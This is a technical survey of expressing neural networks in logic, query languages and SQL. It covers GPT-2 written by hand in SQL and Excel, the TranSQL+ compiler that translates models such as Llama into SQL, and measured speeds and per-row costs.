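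The third used FB15k-237, a benchmark of facts about 14,541 entities connected by 237 relations. Given an entity and a relation, the program ranks all the entities as possible answers. It scores 1 if the right answer comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, and its average score was 0.3068. Shah and Zadrozny cite about 0.29 for TransE, an older and simpler method, and 0.478 for a recent leading method.

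They then removed 2,000 direct links from the training data and tested the program on 1,000 of them, which it had to recover by chaining two other relations. The average rose to 0.3346, and the right answer came first 24 per cent of the time. Shah and Zadrozny attribute the higher score to the selection of questions, all of which had a two-step path to the answer. The test also specified which two relations to chain, and choosing them is often the hard part of reasoning.

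The program ranked the right answer first in a quarter of cases, which is far from reliable, though the study did not try Domingos's zero-temperature setting. Shah and Zadrozny tested only rules and knowledge graphs and left attention to future work, so their results give little evidence of how a language model would behave in tensor logic.

### Models are already dataflow graphs

Machine-learning frameworks already represent models as graphs of operations. ONNX, a file format for moving models between frameworks, stores a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication and whose edges are the arrays passing between them. Translating a model into another dataflow language replaces each node with an equivalent one and keeps the connections. The order of computation may change, but the model computes the same function, apart from rounding.

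The order can greatly affect speed. Suppose a program computes ABv, where A and B are 1,000 by 1,000 matrices and v is a vector. Computing AB first takes about a billion multiplications. Computing Bv first and then multiplying by A takes two million and gives the same result.

*Galley* (Deeds, Ahrens and colleagues, 2024) makes such choices automatically, much as a database plans a query. The user writes a formula in an extended Einstein notation, and Galley chooses the order of the sums, the order of the loops and the storage format of each intermediate array. It ran between 1 and 300 times as fast as competing methods on machine learning over joined tables, and it counted small patterns in graphs 5 to 20 times as fast as a leading relational database.

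These workloads use arrays that are mostly zeros, which Galley can skip. A typical trained transformer has few zeros in its weights. Attention also applies softmax between its two matrix multiplications, so no planner can multiply the keys by the values first. For these reasons, speedups of this size would probably not carry over to GPT-2.

### Asking questions about a whole network

Running a network on one input shows only its output for that input. Someone checking a network that approves loans may also want to know whether a tiny change to an application could reverse the decision, or which parts of the network have no effect. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) compares two languages for such questions. Its theorems cover feedforward ReLU networks, which have no attention, normalisation or exponentials, so the results do not apply directly to transformers.

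The first language treats the network as a black box, a function F whose inner workings are hidden. Its formulas use arithmetic, "for all" and "there exists", with variables that range over all real numbers. For example, F is stable around an input *a* if:

```
for all x:  if distance(x, a) < ε  then  |F(x) − F(a)| < δ
```

The other language, FO(SUM), is a white-box language and is essentially an abstraction of SQL without recursion. It stores the network as a set of neurons with biases and a set of connections with weights. Its variables range over neurons, and it can add, multiply, divide, compare, and sum over neurons. A formula for the value of neuron *u* in a given layer uses the values in the layer before:

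```
value(u) = ReLU( bias(u) + sum over v connected to u of weight(v, u) × value(v) )
```

With FO(SUM), one can ask which neurons could be removed without changing the output for a given input by more than some ε. The black-box language cannot express this, because two networks may compute the same function with different neurons.

Grohe and colleagues prove that the white-box language, FO(SUM), can handle many questions about all possible inputs, even though its variables range only over a finite set of neurons. For any fixed number of inputs and layers, and any yes-or-no question in the black-box language that never multiplies two variables together, there is an FO(SUM) formula that gives the right answer for every single-output network with that many inputs and layers.

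The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces. Take the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which needs two hidden neurons. The slope can change only where a neuron switches on, at minus its bias divided by its input weight:

| neuron | input weight | bias | switches on at x = | output weight | f(x) there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
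| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. A query can therefore establish that f(x) never exceeds 1 for any x by checking two rows and the slopes at either end. It can also compute the area under the curve between 0 and 1 as ½. The black-box language cannot express whether such an area is zero, so neither language can express everything the other can.

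This is far from a practical check on a language model. With many inputs, the pieces become regions of a high-dimensional space, and *N* planes can cut a space of *m* dimensions into roughly *N* to the power *m* regions. A four-token prompt gives GPT-2 an input of 3,072 numbers, so *m* would be 3,072.

The number of layers also has to be known. Grohe and colleagues consider a single FO(SUM) formula that must work for networks of every depth and whose answer depends only on the function the network computes. They prove that such a formula gives the same answer for all networks with a given number of inputs and one output, so it cannot even test whether the output for the input 0 is 0.

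The reason is locality, a property that Leonid Libkin and other theorists have studied in the logics behind SQL. A formula without recursion can relate only things that lie within a fixed number of steps of each other, so it fails on networks with long enough chains of neurons that pass a value along unchanged. For the same reason, no single SQL query without recursion can find every ancestor in a family tree of unknown height, at least if it can compare names only for equality. This problem doesn't arise for GPT-2, because its number of layers is fixed.

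*Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) shows that recursion makes it possible to evaluate networks of any depth. Recursion also creates a new problem, because numbers can grow very quickly. A query that starts from 2 and squares the number at each step along a chain of *d* connections ends with 2 to the power 2^*d*, which has 1,234 digits after 12 steps.

In *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) therefore define a restricted language that forbids multiplying two values computed by the recursion. They prove that any fixed query in this language runs in time polynomial in the size of the network. Feedforward networks satisfy the restriction because they multiply computed values only by stored weights, but attention violates it because it multiplies queries by keys, both of which it computes from the residual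 stream. In practice, programs keep the numbers from growing by rounding them to a fixed number of bits.

Some questions stay hard even with recursion. Grohe and colleagues show that if a network's depth is unlimited, deciding whether it ever gives a non-zero output is NP-complete, even with one input and one output. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

### A forward pass as a logical sentence

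Grohe distinguishes these query languages, in which an FO(SUM) formula queries a network stored as data, from attempts to describe transformers themselves in logic. In those attempts, the formula represents the network and is evaluated on the text.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, use first-order logic with majority, or FO(M). Its variables range over positions in a text. Besides "for all" and "there exists", it has a majority quantifier, which is true if a condition holds for at least half the positions. If the text contains only the letters a and b, one can write:

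```
exists i:    a(i) and b(i + 1)      an a comes directly before a b
majority i:  b(i)                   at least half the letters are b
```

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem concerns transformers that answer yes or no about a text. The transformer must use the same weights for texts of every length, and the number of bits in each number it computes may grow at most in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. For any such transformer, a single FO(M) sentence gives the same answer on every text. They note that the result would also hold with a causal mask or for a model that predicts the next token.

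The logic includes the majority quantifier because attention can spread its weight evenly over a text and so measure, for instance, what share of the letters are b. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) reports that plain first-order logic is enough for transformers with hard attention, a simplified form without softmax's graded weights, but too weak for those with soft attention. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), by Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, instead uses a logic that can count positions.

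Merrill and Sabharwal object that Chiang and colleagues' result assumes a fixed number of bits. At fixed precision, when attention is spread evenly over a long enough text, each token's share rounds to zero. They estimate that this happens beyond about 2,000 tokens with 8-bit numbers, but only beyond about 100 million with 16-bit ones. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so letting the precision grow is an idealisation, but it keeps a limit on very long texts from obscuring what a model can do with ordinary ones.

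The proof begins with the dataflow graphs, one for each text length, which all have the same number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal replace each node with a circuit of threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. A longer text needs more gates, but the longest path through the circuit stays within a fixed limit. The problems that such circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates form the class TC⁰. Earlier work had shown that FO(M) describes exactly this class, if a simple procedure can generate the circuits.

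Grohe gives the same upper limit, TC⁰, for any fixed FO(SUM) query run on networks with rational weights. A single forward pass and a non-recursive query with sums therefore share this limit, although that does not make them equivalent.

The limit is the most useful part of the result. It applies to every transformer that meets the assumptions, however large it is and however well somebody trains it. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that no such transformer can compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. (The permanent is like the determinant, but with every term added.)

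The sentence itself would probably help a reader much less. FO(M) has a short list of grammatical rules, but a sentence in it can be enormous. The proof puts the network's weights into the circuits and then into the sentence without shortening them. For GPT-2, the sentence would be an exact translation but not a shorter program, because it would have to include whatever the 124 million weights contribute to the answer.

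The theorem also implies that, for any text, the transformer's answer equals one binary digit of the result of a single integer division. The two integers depend on the transformer and the text, and the complexity lies in constructing them. Expressing GPT-2's output in this simple form therefore does little to explain how the model works.

Merrill and Sabharwal are more hopeful about FO(M). Each part of an FO(M) sentence states a condition on the text, such as "some a comes before this b", whereas a hidden vector can't be read this way. They suggest that FO(M), or a version that is easier to use, could be a target language for programs extracted from transformers, but they leave the translation of real models to future work. Their theorem shows that transformers can be translated into FO(M) sentences, but not that every FO(M) sentence can be translated into a transformer. They believe that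 many FO(M) sentences describe something no transformer can compute.

### Generating many tokens

The theorem covers a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof fails once the model's output tokens become part of its input. If the 12-layer GPT-2 generates 1,000 tokens, each pass needs the previous token, so the last token can depend on 12,000 layers computed one after another.

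If the number of generated tokens is fixed in advance, one can still join the passes into a larger circuit of fixed depth and write a longer logical sentence for it. This stops working when the number of tokens grows with the length of the prompt, or when the model runs until it produces an end-of-text token. The depth then has no fixed limit, as with the networks of unknown depth, and a single program for all cases needs recursion. The theorem still limits how the model chooses each token given the text so far, but it does not rule out a model solving a problem that is too hard for one pass by writing out a long calculation.

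## Transformers written by hand in SQL and spreadsheets

A SQL program that generates text needs two loops, one over the model's layers and one over the tokens it produces. Alex Bolenok, the programmer who writes the blog Explain Extended, wrote both by hand. Every New Year he publishes a SQL query for an unusual task, such as decoding GIF images. For his post of 31 December 2023, he began by asking ChatGPT to implement a large language model in SQL. It replied that SQL was unsuitable because such a model needs complex algorithms and often a deep learning framework.

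Bolenok showed that GPT-2 small can run in SQL by writing a single query that takes a prompt and returns the continued text. The query is 498 lines long, according to *GPT in 500 lines of SQL* (Willison, 2024).

### GPT-2 in one query

The query reads from 18 tables, which an installation script fills with OpenAI's published weights and token dictionary. Six of them hold nearly all the weights:

| table | contents | rows | numbers per row |
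|---|---|---|---|
| `wte` | token vectors | 50,257 | 768 |
| `wpe` | position vectors | 1,024 | 768 |
| `c_attn_w` | weights for queries, keys and values | 2,304 per layer | 768 |
| `c_proj_w` | weights for the attention output | 768 per layer | 768 |
| `mlp_c_fc_w` | first half of the feed-forward layer | 3,072 per layer | 768 |
| `mlp_c_proj_w` | second half of the feed-forward layer | 768 per layer | 3,072 |

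Ten smaller tables hold the biases and the normalisation scales and shifts. The last two hold the token dictionary and the characters that stand for each byte in it.

This layout is better suited to the arithmetic than to studying the weights. Each row of `mlp_c_fc_w` is the reading vector of one feed-forward feature, so a simple filter can fetch it. The same feature's writing vector is spread over 768 rows of `mlp_c_proj_w`, so a reader has to extract the right entry from each row and combine them.

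Bolenok normally restricts his New Year posts to plain SQL, but he made an exception for pgvector, whose vector type made the program faster than it had been with ordinary arrays. He also expected PostgreSQL to include pgvector or something like it within two or three releases. The extension is compiled code, so some of the arithmetic happens outside SQL, but the slower version with arrays shows that the program can run without it.

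The tokenizer is a recursive query with another recursive query inside it. The outer one starts with single characters. In each round it looks up every neighbouring pair in the dictionary, chooses the pair with the lowest token number and merges it wherever it occurs. The inner one walks along the word, moving two places if it meets the chosen pair and one place otherwise. Bolenok demonstrates this on the invented word "Mississippilessly". These are the start and four of the ten rounds:

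| round | merged pair | token number | fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 17 single letters |
| 1 | is | 271 | M is s is s i p p i l e s s l y |
| 2 | es | 274 | M is s is s i p p i l es s l y |
| 9 | Miss | 17140 | Miss iss ipp il ess ly |
| 10 | iless | 30608 | Miss iss ipp iless ly |

After round 10, no neighbouring pair is in the dictionary, so the recursion stops with five tokens.

A reader asked in the comments why the query began with the pair "is" when "ss" occurs more often in the word. Bolenok answered that the query only looks up the order, which came from the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The reader had mistaken the tokenizer for the procedure that built the dictionary. The order is stored in a table, so no one could tell from the code alone which pair would come first.

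Before merging anything, the query splits the prompt into words with a search pattern. PostgreSQL lacks some of the Unicode features in OpenAI's pattern, so Bolenok adapted it, "probably killing proper Unicode support in the process". The query may therefore tokenize some texts in other alphabets differently from the original model.

The rest of the query has one recursion over tokens and, inside it, another over layers. In outline:

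```
tokens so far:
    start with the tokens of the prompt
    repeat:
        residual stream:
            start with token vectors plus position vectors
            repeat for layers 1 to 12:
                attention, then the feed-forward layer
        score the vocabulary and pick the next token
        append it to the tokens so far
    stop at the length limit or an end-of-text token
```

To pick a token, the query keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, divides them by a temperature and applies softmax. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Among the five best candidates after "PostgreSQL is great", " for" has a probability of 74 per cent at temperature 0.5 but only 33 per cent at temperature 2. The query then adds up the probabilities from the smallest to the largest, which gives each token its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1. At temperature 2:

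| token | probability | from | to |
|---|---|---|---|
| " to" | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| " at" | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| "." | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| "," | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| " for" | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

PostgreSQL draws a random number, and the query selects the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.5 would pick the comma.

Given the prompt "Happy New Year! I wish you", the program returned "Happy New Year! I wish you all the best in your new year!" Bolenok writes that he sampled from the five best candidates at temperature 2. The query he printed keeps only the best candidate, so the random draw would have no effect.

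The post gives the running time as 2 minutes and 44 seconds. When a reader asked how this compared with other programs that run on an ordinary processor, Bolenok replied, "Of course it is slower, it takes 3 minutes to generate 10 tokens." He added that ChatGPT had been "kinda right" about SQL being unsuitable.

Part of the delay comes from leaving out the key-value cache. The prompt has seven tokens, so the first forward pass processes seven tokens, the second eight, and so on up to sixteen in the tenth, for a total of 115. With a cache, the program would process only 16, the seven prompt tokens in the first pass and one new token in each of the other nine. That would remove about six-sevenths of the matrix arithmetic, though the database overhead would not necessarily shrink as much.

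### Rewriting the query for readers

Bolenok's query is short for a language model, at five hundred lines, but some of its subqueries are six levels deep. In a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *From PostgreSQL to DuckDB*, Claessens (2025) moved the query to DuckDB, a database designed for analysis, and tried to make it readable enough for teaching.

Moving it initially made it harder to read. DuckDB, like standard PostgreSQL at the time, had no vector type. It could compute the dot product of two arrays but could not add them, so `v1 + v2` turned into this:

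```sql
LIST_TRANSFORM(LIST_ZIP(v1, v2), x -> x[1] + x[2])
```

Claessens wrote such expressions as macros, which are names that the database replaces with longer code. The addition became `vec_add(v1, v2)`. The query uses five macros in 14 places, and each macro stands for four to seven operations.

She also split subqueries that did two jobs. One of Bolenok's normalises the residual stream and then computes the queries, keys and values; in her version, each job has its own named step. She removed subqueries that only passed columns along, and replaced column names such as `x` and `y` with `row_id` and `col_id`. The thesis counts the effects:

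| | PostgreSQL | DuckDB, first version | DuckDB, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| named steps | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| query blocks | 79 | 85 | 74 |
| deepest nesting | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| blocks nested more than two deep | 19 | 20 | 7 |

The recursion over layers inside the recursion over tokens already accounts for two levels of nesting, so little avoidable nesting remains. There are more named steps because Claessens replaced nested subqueries with steps that read from top to bottom.

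These numbers describe the structure of the code. Claessens did not test whether people understood the new version faster or made fewer mistakes, and she writes that there is no way to measure how well many of her strategies work. The changes probably help someone who already knows SQL, since less nesting means fewer things to keep in mind, but the thesis does not show how much.

The clearer code cost nothing in speed. Claessens averaged ten runs of each version on Bolenok's New Year prompt:

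| version | one new token | eight new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 7.46 s | 87.05 s |
| DuckDB, first version | 33.34 s | |
| DuckDB, rewritten for readability | 32.68 s | |
| DuckDB, layer number looked up inside the inner query | 6.87 s | 44.37 s |
| DuckDB, intermediate results also stored | 5.85 s | 37.79 s |

The largest gain came from a small change. The steps inside each layer had taken the layer number from a subquery outside them, which DuckDB handled badly. Claessens copied that subquery into the steps, although this broke her own rule against repeating code.

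She then found that DuckDB was computing some steps several times. To count the rows, she inserted a Python function that recorded each time the database called it. The normalisation step before attention should have produced 180 rows but produced 1,080. When she told DuckDB to store the intermediate results, every step produced the expected number of rows. The repetition wasn't visible in the query because SQL lets the database decide how to compute the result.

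Claessens also points out that the query runs the model once more than it needs to, because it picks another token before checking whether to stop. Her row counts confirm the extra pass in DuckDB, but the timings suggest that PostgreSQL skipped it. To add one token to a seven-token prompt, the model processes 7 tokens without the extra pass and 15 with it. To add eight, it processes 84 without it and 99 with it. Without the extra pass, adding eight tokens should therefore take about 12 times as long as adding one, compared with 6.6 times with it. The measured ratio was 11.7 in PostgreSQL and 6.5 in the first of the two faster DuckDB versions. If this explanation is right, DuckDB ran each pass more than twice as fast as PostgreSQL, although their times for adding one token are nearly equal.

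The more readable query still had mistakes. In the first DuckDB version, the tokenizer merged letters from different words, so "Hello world" produced the fragment "ewe". Claessens noticed and fixed this. But her tokenizer also chooses the pair with the highest token number, while GPT-2's and Bolenok's choose the lowest. In "Mississippilessly", it could not begin with "is" because "pp" has a higher number. The thesis still contains this error, although it describes the rule in words and prints it in clear, commented code.

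The problem does not show up with the New Year prompt. The prompt splits into seven words and punctuation marks, and Claessens reports seven tokens, so each piece became a single token. But her program completed the sentence with "all the best for the new year!", while Bolenok's produced "all the best in your new year!" She kept only the best candidate, which removes any randomness. If Bolenok used five, as he writes, chance could explain the difference. If he also used one, the two programs must have computed different scores. Both sentences are sensible English, so the text alone does not show which explanation is correct.

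### Packaging the model as an extension

Bolenok and Claessens only run a finished model, but *pg_gpt2* (seanwevans, 2025) also trains one inside PostgreSQL. Training starts with a forward pass on a known text. The program then computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 per cent gives 4.6. The program then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

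For backpropagation, pg_gpt2 writes a row to a table, called the tape, for each operation in the forward pass. A SQL function then reads the tape from the newest row to the oldest, passing gradients back from each operation's output to its inputs. Users can query the parameter table, which holds the resulting gradients next to the weights, and another table that records the loss at every training step.

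C functions do most of the arithmetic. They multiply and add matrices, normalise vectors, and compute GELU, softmax and the loss, while SQL functions call them in order and keep the records. GitHub lists C as the project's main language but gives no line-by-line split. seanwevans presents the project as a demonstration that relational algebra alone can express this kind of learning, but its use of C functions contradicts that claim. The small networks that Schüle and colleagues trained with joins and sums are better evidence for it.

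The C functions also make the weights harder to inspect. They store whole matrices as binary data, so a query can find the row that holds a layer's weights but has to unpack it before comparing two weights. seanwevans claims bit-for-bit agreement with PyTorch and speeds comparable to specialised matrix software, but the project's introduction includes no measurements of either.

*pg_infer 1.0.0 released* (Burd, May 2026) announced a later extension that is closer to a tool for inspecting models. The extension presents the embeddings, activations and feature labels of small transformers as tables. Users can filter these tables and join them with other data in short queries, without writing out the forward pass.

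### GPT-2 in a spreadsheet

Ishan Anand, a software developer, built GPT-2 small in Microsoft Excel. The file is 1.25GB (Tom's Hardware, *ChatGPT's ancestor GPT-2 jammed into 1.25GB Excel sheet*), or about ten bytes for each of the model's 124 million weights. According to The Decoder's *Developer squeezes entire GPT-2 AI model into a single Excel spreadsheet*, Anand started in Google Sheets but ran out of storage space, and he found the tokenizer particularly difficult.

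The user types words into cells and reads the result in others. Office Watch reports that the file accepts at most ten tokens, compared with 1,024 for the original model. The formulas must be in place before the user types a prompt, so a longer limit would need more cells even if most prompts left them empty. Anand advises against opening the file on a Mac or in an online spreadsheet program because it performs poorly on both.

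Intermediate numbers are easier to inspect and change in Excel than in SQL. A database returns the final rows of a query and normally discards the results of the named steps, so seeing them means changing the query and running it again. In a spreadsheet, every intermediate number stays in its cell. Clicking on the cell shows its formula, and changing a number makes Excel recalculate everything that depends on it.

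Anand uses the file for teaching. *AI entrepreneur Ishan Anand demystifies large language models through hands-on learning* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2024) describes a workshop for business students in which he used it. He also argues that the layout helps explain why models often do better when they write out their reasoning. Each token they write gives them another pass through the layers, and the spreadsheet shows how much calculation one pass contains.

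He goes further in his slogan, "If you can understand a spreadsheet, then you can understand AI." Someone who follows his formulas can learn how GPT-2 computes a score, but the formulas alone don't explain why " all" should score higher than " none" after a particular prompt, because they are the same whichever word scores higher.

### Readable code and readable weights

These programs show that GPT-2's forward pass can run without neural network software. Bolenok's query uses only joins, sums and common mathematical functions, and he stops it at successive stages to print the numbers. He took only the weights from elsewhere, and they are stored as numbers in ordinary tables.

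But whatever makes GPT-2 continue "I wish you" with "all the best" is in the weight tables. His 498-line query contains nothing about English grammar or New Year greetings, so a person could memorize it without being able to predict those words. If somebody replaced every weight with a random number, the query would still run unchanged, but it would print nonsense.

The tokenizer is more predictable than the forward pass. Anyone with the dictionary can work out the five tokens of "Mississippilessly" on paper, because the entries are readable pieces of text and the rule for choosing between them is short. The forward pass for the seven-token prompt multiplies more than 600 million pairs of numbers. Doing all of this by hand would give the right scores but no shorter explanation of them.

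Claessens's new names mark the same boundary. She could rename `x` to `row_id` because she knew it held a row number, but she kept Bolenok's name `values` for the column that holds the residual stream. That column could easily be given a more descriptive name, but each of its cells contains 768 numbers, and nobody has names for the individual numbers.

Bolenok introduces these vectors with the word "subpoena", which is certainly a noun, arguably a verb and very much a legal term. As a teaching device, he imagines a separate dimension for each such property. He writes only that a real dimension, such as number 247, surely encodes something and that it is hard to tell what.

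In his talk *Spreadsheets-are-all-you-need*, Anand (2024) gets closer to what a model's vectors mean by using a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rewrite those vectors as sums of a few directions from a large collection. Researchers can then look at the texts that activate a direction and try to label it. Anand's example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened one such direction. The label for that direction came from training the autoencoder and studying its behaviour on many texts, which neither a spreadsheet nor a SQL query does by itself.

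## Compilers that turn models into SQL, and their measured speed

Bolenok's query runs only GPT-2. Llama encodes word order by rotation, normalises its vectors differently and shares keys among heads, so running it in PostgreSQL would mean rewriting most of the SQL. Wenbo Sun and Rihan Hai of Delft University of Technology, with several colleagues, automated this work with a compiler that reads a description of a model and writes the queries. In their tests, the queries ran far faster than software made for running language models when the model was too big for the computer's memory, and mostly slower when it fitted.

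### From small networks to Llama

In *The Duck's Brain* (2023), Schüle, Neumann and Kemper had already run neural networks in SQL. Even for their tiny networks, storing one number per row took about ten times as much memory as using arrays.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Database is All You Need* that the number of rows in such designs grows quadratically with the size of the network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and doubling both gives four million. Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion weights, so a table with one weight per row would take 96 GB at four bytes per weight and four for each of two indices. The weights alone would take 32 GB. With 64 weights in each row, the indices would add only about 1 GB.

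Their first tool, TranSQL, therefore cuts the weights into chunks whose length suits the processor. Many processors have instructions that multiply several pairs of numbers at once. AVX-512 instructions handle 16 pairs of 32-bit numbers, so TranSQL stores 16 weights per row on machines that support them. Llama's key and value matrices have the same shape, so a single row can hold a piece of each.

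TranSQL generated text with Llama 3 8B in the ClickHouse database, but its developers published no timings with that demonstration. They then built TranSQL+, which *Database as Runtime* (Sun, Li and Hai, 2025) demonstrates on DuckDB. TranSQL+ translates individual operations, such as a matrix multiplication or an addition, instead of whole transformer layers, so in principle it can translate any model made of operations it supports.

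### From a graph to a query

The compiler starts from the model's ONNX graph, sorted so that each operation comes after those that supply its inputs. It records the shape of every array, then identifies computations it can do in advance. For example, attention in Llama divides every score by √128. The divisor is constant, so a compiler can multiply the stored query weights by 1/√128 once and leave the division out of the SQL query.

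Operations that only rearrange an array also disappear. Suppose the graph turns an array of 32 rows and 64 columns into two groups of 16 rows. No number changes, and the query that uses the array next can work out the new indices as it reads:

```sql
SELECT i // 16 AS group_no, i % 16 AS row_no, j, x
FROM input;
```

Row 20 becomes row 4 of group 1, counting from zero.

The compiler then maps each remaining operation to a relational function, Sun and colleagues' term for a combination of joins, sums and column calculations. It chooses the function based on which indices are shared and which are free. Shared indices must match between the inputs, so the compiler joins on them. Free indices belong to only one input and remain in the result, so the compiler groups by them.

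| operation | free indices | shared indices | relational function |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = AB | i, j | k | join on k, group by i and j, sum the products |
| A + B | none | i, k | join on i and k, add |
| A × constant | none | none | multiply in each row, without a join |

With chunks, the chunk number replaces *k*. The compiler needs no special handling for attention, because it receives attention as two matrix multiplications with a scaling and a softmax between them.

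These relational functions form a second graph with the same connections as the first. The compiler writes each function in the chosen database's SQL dialect. If the database lacks a vector operation, the compiler adds a user-defined function, which is code that queries can call by name. The ClickHouse version needed such functions to multiply vectors entry by entry, and to split and rejoin the two halves of a vector for Llama's rotation.

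The need for these functions limits TranSQL+'s portability. Sun and colleagues point out that SQLite runs on billions of devices, but somebody would have to supply the vector functions before Llama could run there. Still, each function does only one small step, and the joins and sums remain ordinary SQL. PostgresML, a machine learning extension for PostgreSQL, by contrast runs a whole model inside a function, so the database cannot plan or display the steps within it.

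If every operation were a separate query, the database would write thousands of intermediate tables and read them back. The compiler therefore merges neighbouring queries into longer statements, with the earlier queries as named steps, and combines simple calculations into one. This saves time but makes the computation harder to inspect, because anyone who wants to see the attention weights has to split the statement again.

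The key-value cache is still stored as a table. Each row holds a layer number, a token position, a head number, a key and a value. In the ClickHouse version, the database can load one layer's keys and values into memory while it runs another query.

Llama 3 8B adds 256 rows to the key-value cache table for each token, one for each of the 8 key heads in each of the 32 layers. Each row holds 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. The cache for a 500-token text takes up about 131 MB, much less than the weights. Users can filter it by token or layer like any other table.

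The demonstration program also lets users choose a layer and read its SQL, its weights and the database's plan for running the query. It reports the time and peak memory for each token.

### Llama with 8 GB of memory

In February 2025, Sun and colleagues published timings for Llama 3.1 8B in DuckDB. The model's weights took up 31 GB, and the program had only 8 GB of memory and 6 processor cores. The team compared it with llama.cpp, a widely used C++ program for running language models on ordinary processors, which can also load weights from disk as needed. The prompts had 10, 100, 200 and 500 tokens.

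The speed tests measured the time to the first token and the time per output token. The first covers prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt. The second covers decoding, in which it processes one new token per forward pass.

DuckDB took less than 10 seconds for each output token, while llama.cpp took more than 300. The claim that SQL can be 30 times faster comes from this comparison. DuckDB also produced the first token sooner for the three shorter prompts, but llama.cpp was faster for the 500-token prompt.

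The 300 seconds is surprisingly long, because each token requires only one pass through the weights. Reading 31 GB in that time means about 0.1 GB per second, which is very slow for a modern disk. Llama.cpp normally maps its weight file into memory and lets the operating system fetch each part when the program needs it. Every forward pass uses the weights in the same order, so if only a quarter of them fit in memory, the system may keep discarding parts that will soon be needed again. It may also fetch them in small pieces. If this is what happened, the test mainly compared two ways of reading a large file, which databases do well.

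DuckDB's time per token is close to the minimum a fast disk allows. Even if 8 GB of weights stayed in memory, DuckDB would have to read the other 23 GB from disk for every token, which takes 4.6 seconds at 5 GB per second. Reading them from a memory card at 0.1 GB per second would take almost four minutes, so the result may not carry over to the Raspberry Pi clusters that Sun and colleagues mention as a possible use.

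### With enough memory

In the same study, Sun and colleagues also ran tests using the whole machine, which had 48 cores and 96 GB of memory, and added PyTorch, running without a GPU, to the comparison. The database often took around ten times as long as PyTorch or llama.cpp to produce the first token. It came closer on later tokens if it kept all its tables in memory. Sun and colleagues conclude that a database does not match specialised software when resources are unlimited, and say that they aimed for comparable performance without special hardware.

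DuckDB could hold the tables in memory or read them from disk when needed. When reading from disk, the 31 GB model used less than 20 GB of memory at its peak, while PyTorch had to load all the weights. DuckDB's in-memory mode used more memory than expected because the database also stores indexes and descriptions of its tables.

The saving in memory came at a price in speed. For Llama 3.1 8B and a 10-token prompt, reading from disk added 50 per cent to the time to the first token. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, Sun and colleagues list both times at three chunk lengths:

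| weights per row | tables | first token | each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | on disk | 5.59 s | 0.97 s |
| 64 | on disk | 5.80 s | 1.00 s |
| 128 | on disk | 5.15 s | 1.36 s |
| 32 | in memory | 4.81 s | 0.34 s |
| 64 | in memory | 3.71 s | 0.23 s |
| 128 | in memory | 3.39 s | 0.35 s |

They chose a length of 64 for all their other tests. With the tables in memory, decoding was about a third faster at 64 than at the other two lengths, although 128 was slightly faster for the first token.

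The decoding time of 0.23 seconds is respectable. The 3B model has about 13 GB of weights at 32 bits each, so DuckDB read them at roughly 56 GB per second. The disk mode read about 13 GB per second, which is more than most single disks can deliver. Much of that data probably came from memory, since the machine had plenty to spare. The 8 GB test therefore better shows how the system behaves when it depends on a disk.

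### What each row costs

The slow first tokens come largely from the work a database does on every row, which one can estimate for GPT-2 small. In each layer, one token's vector meets 2,304 weight vectors for the queries, keys and values, 768 for the attention output, 3,072 in the first half of the feed-forward layer and 768 in the second half. All have 768 numbers except the last group, which have 3,072. Scoring the vocabulary takes another 50,257 dot products:

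```
dot products:     12 × (2,304 + 768 + 3,072 + 768) + 50,257     =     133,201
multiplications:  12 × (2,304 + 768 + 3,072 + 4 × 768) × 768
                  + 50,257 × 768                                = 123,532,032
```

Attention itself adds 18,432 multiplications for each token the new token can attend to. At GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, this increases the total by about 15 per cent.

The number of multiplications is the same in every storage layout, but the number of rows is not. For each row that a join produces, the database has to find the match, pass on the columns, look up the group and add to its total. Suppose this takes 10 nanoseconds, or 30 cycles of a 3 GHz processor core:

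| weights per row | joined rows per token | time spent on rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123,532,032 | 1.24 s |
| 16 | 7,720,752 | 0.077 s |
| 64 | 1,930,188 | 0.019 s |
| whole vector | 133,201 | 0.001 s |

A core that multiplies and adds 16 pairs per cycle could do the arithmetic in 0.003 seconds, so with one weight per row it would spend about 99.8 per cent of its time on bookkeeping. The 10 nanoseconds per row are an assumption, and DuckDB lowers the actual overhead by processing rows in batches, but the gap between bookkeeping and arithmetic time explains why every fast version uses chunks.

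A matrix library such as BLAS, which PyTorch uses, does almost none of this bookkeeping. It finds each number by its position in memory, so it has nothing to match. It also loads a block of weights into the processor's fast cache and uses it for many tokens before loading the next. Sun and colleagues did not connect DuckDB to such a library, but they expect that doing so would close much of the gap.

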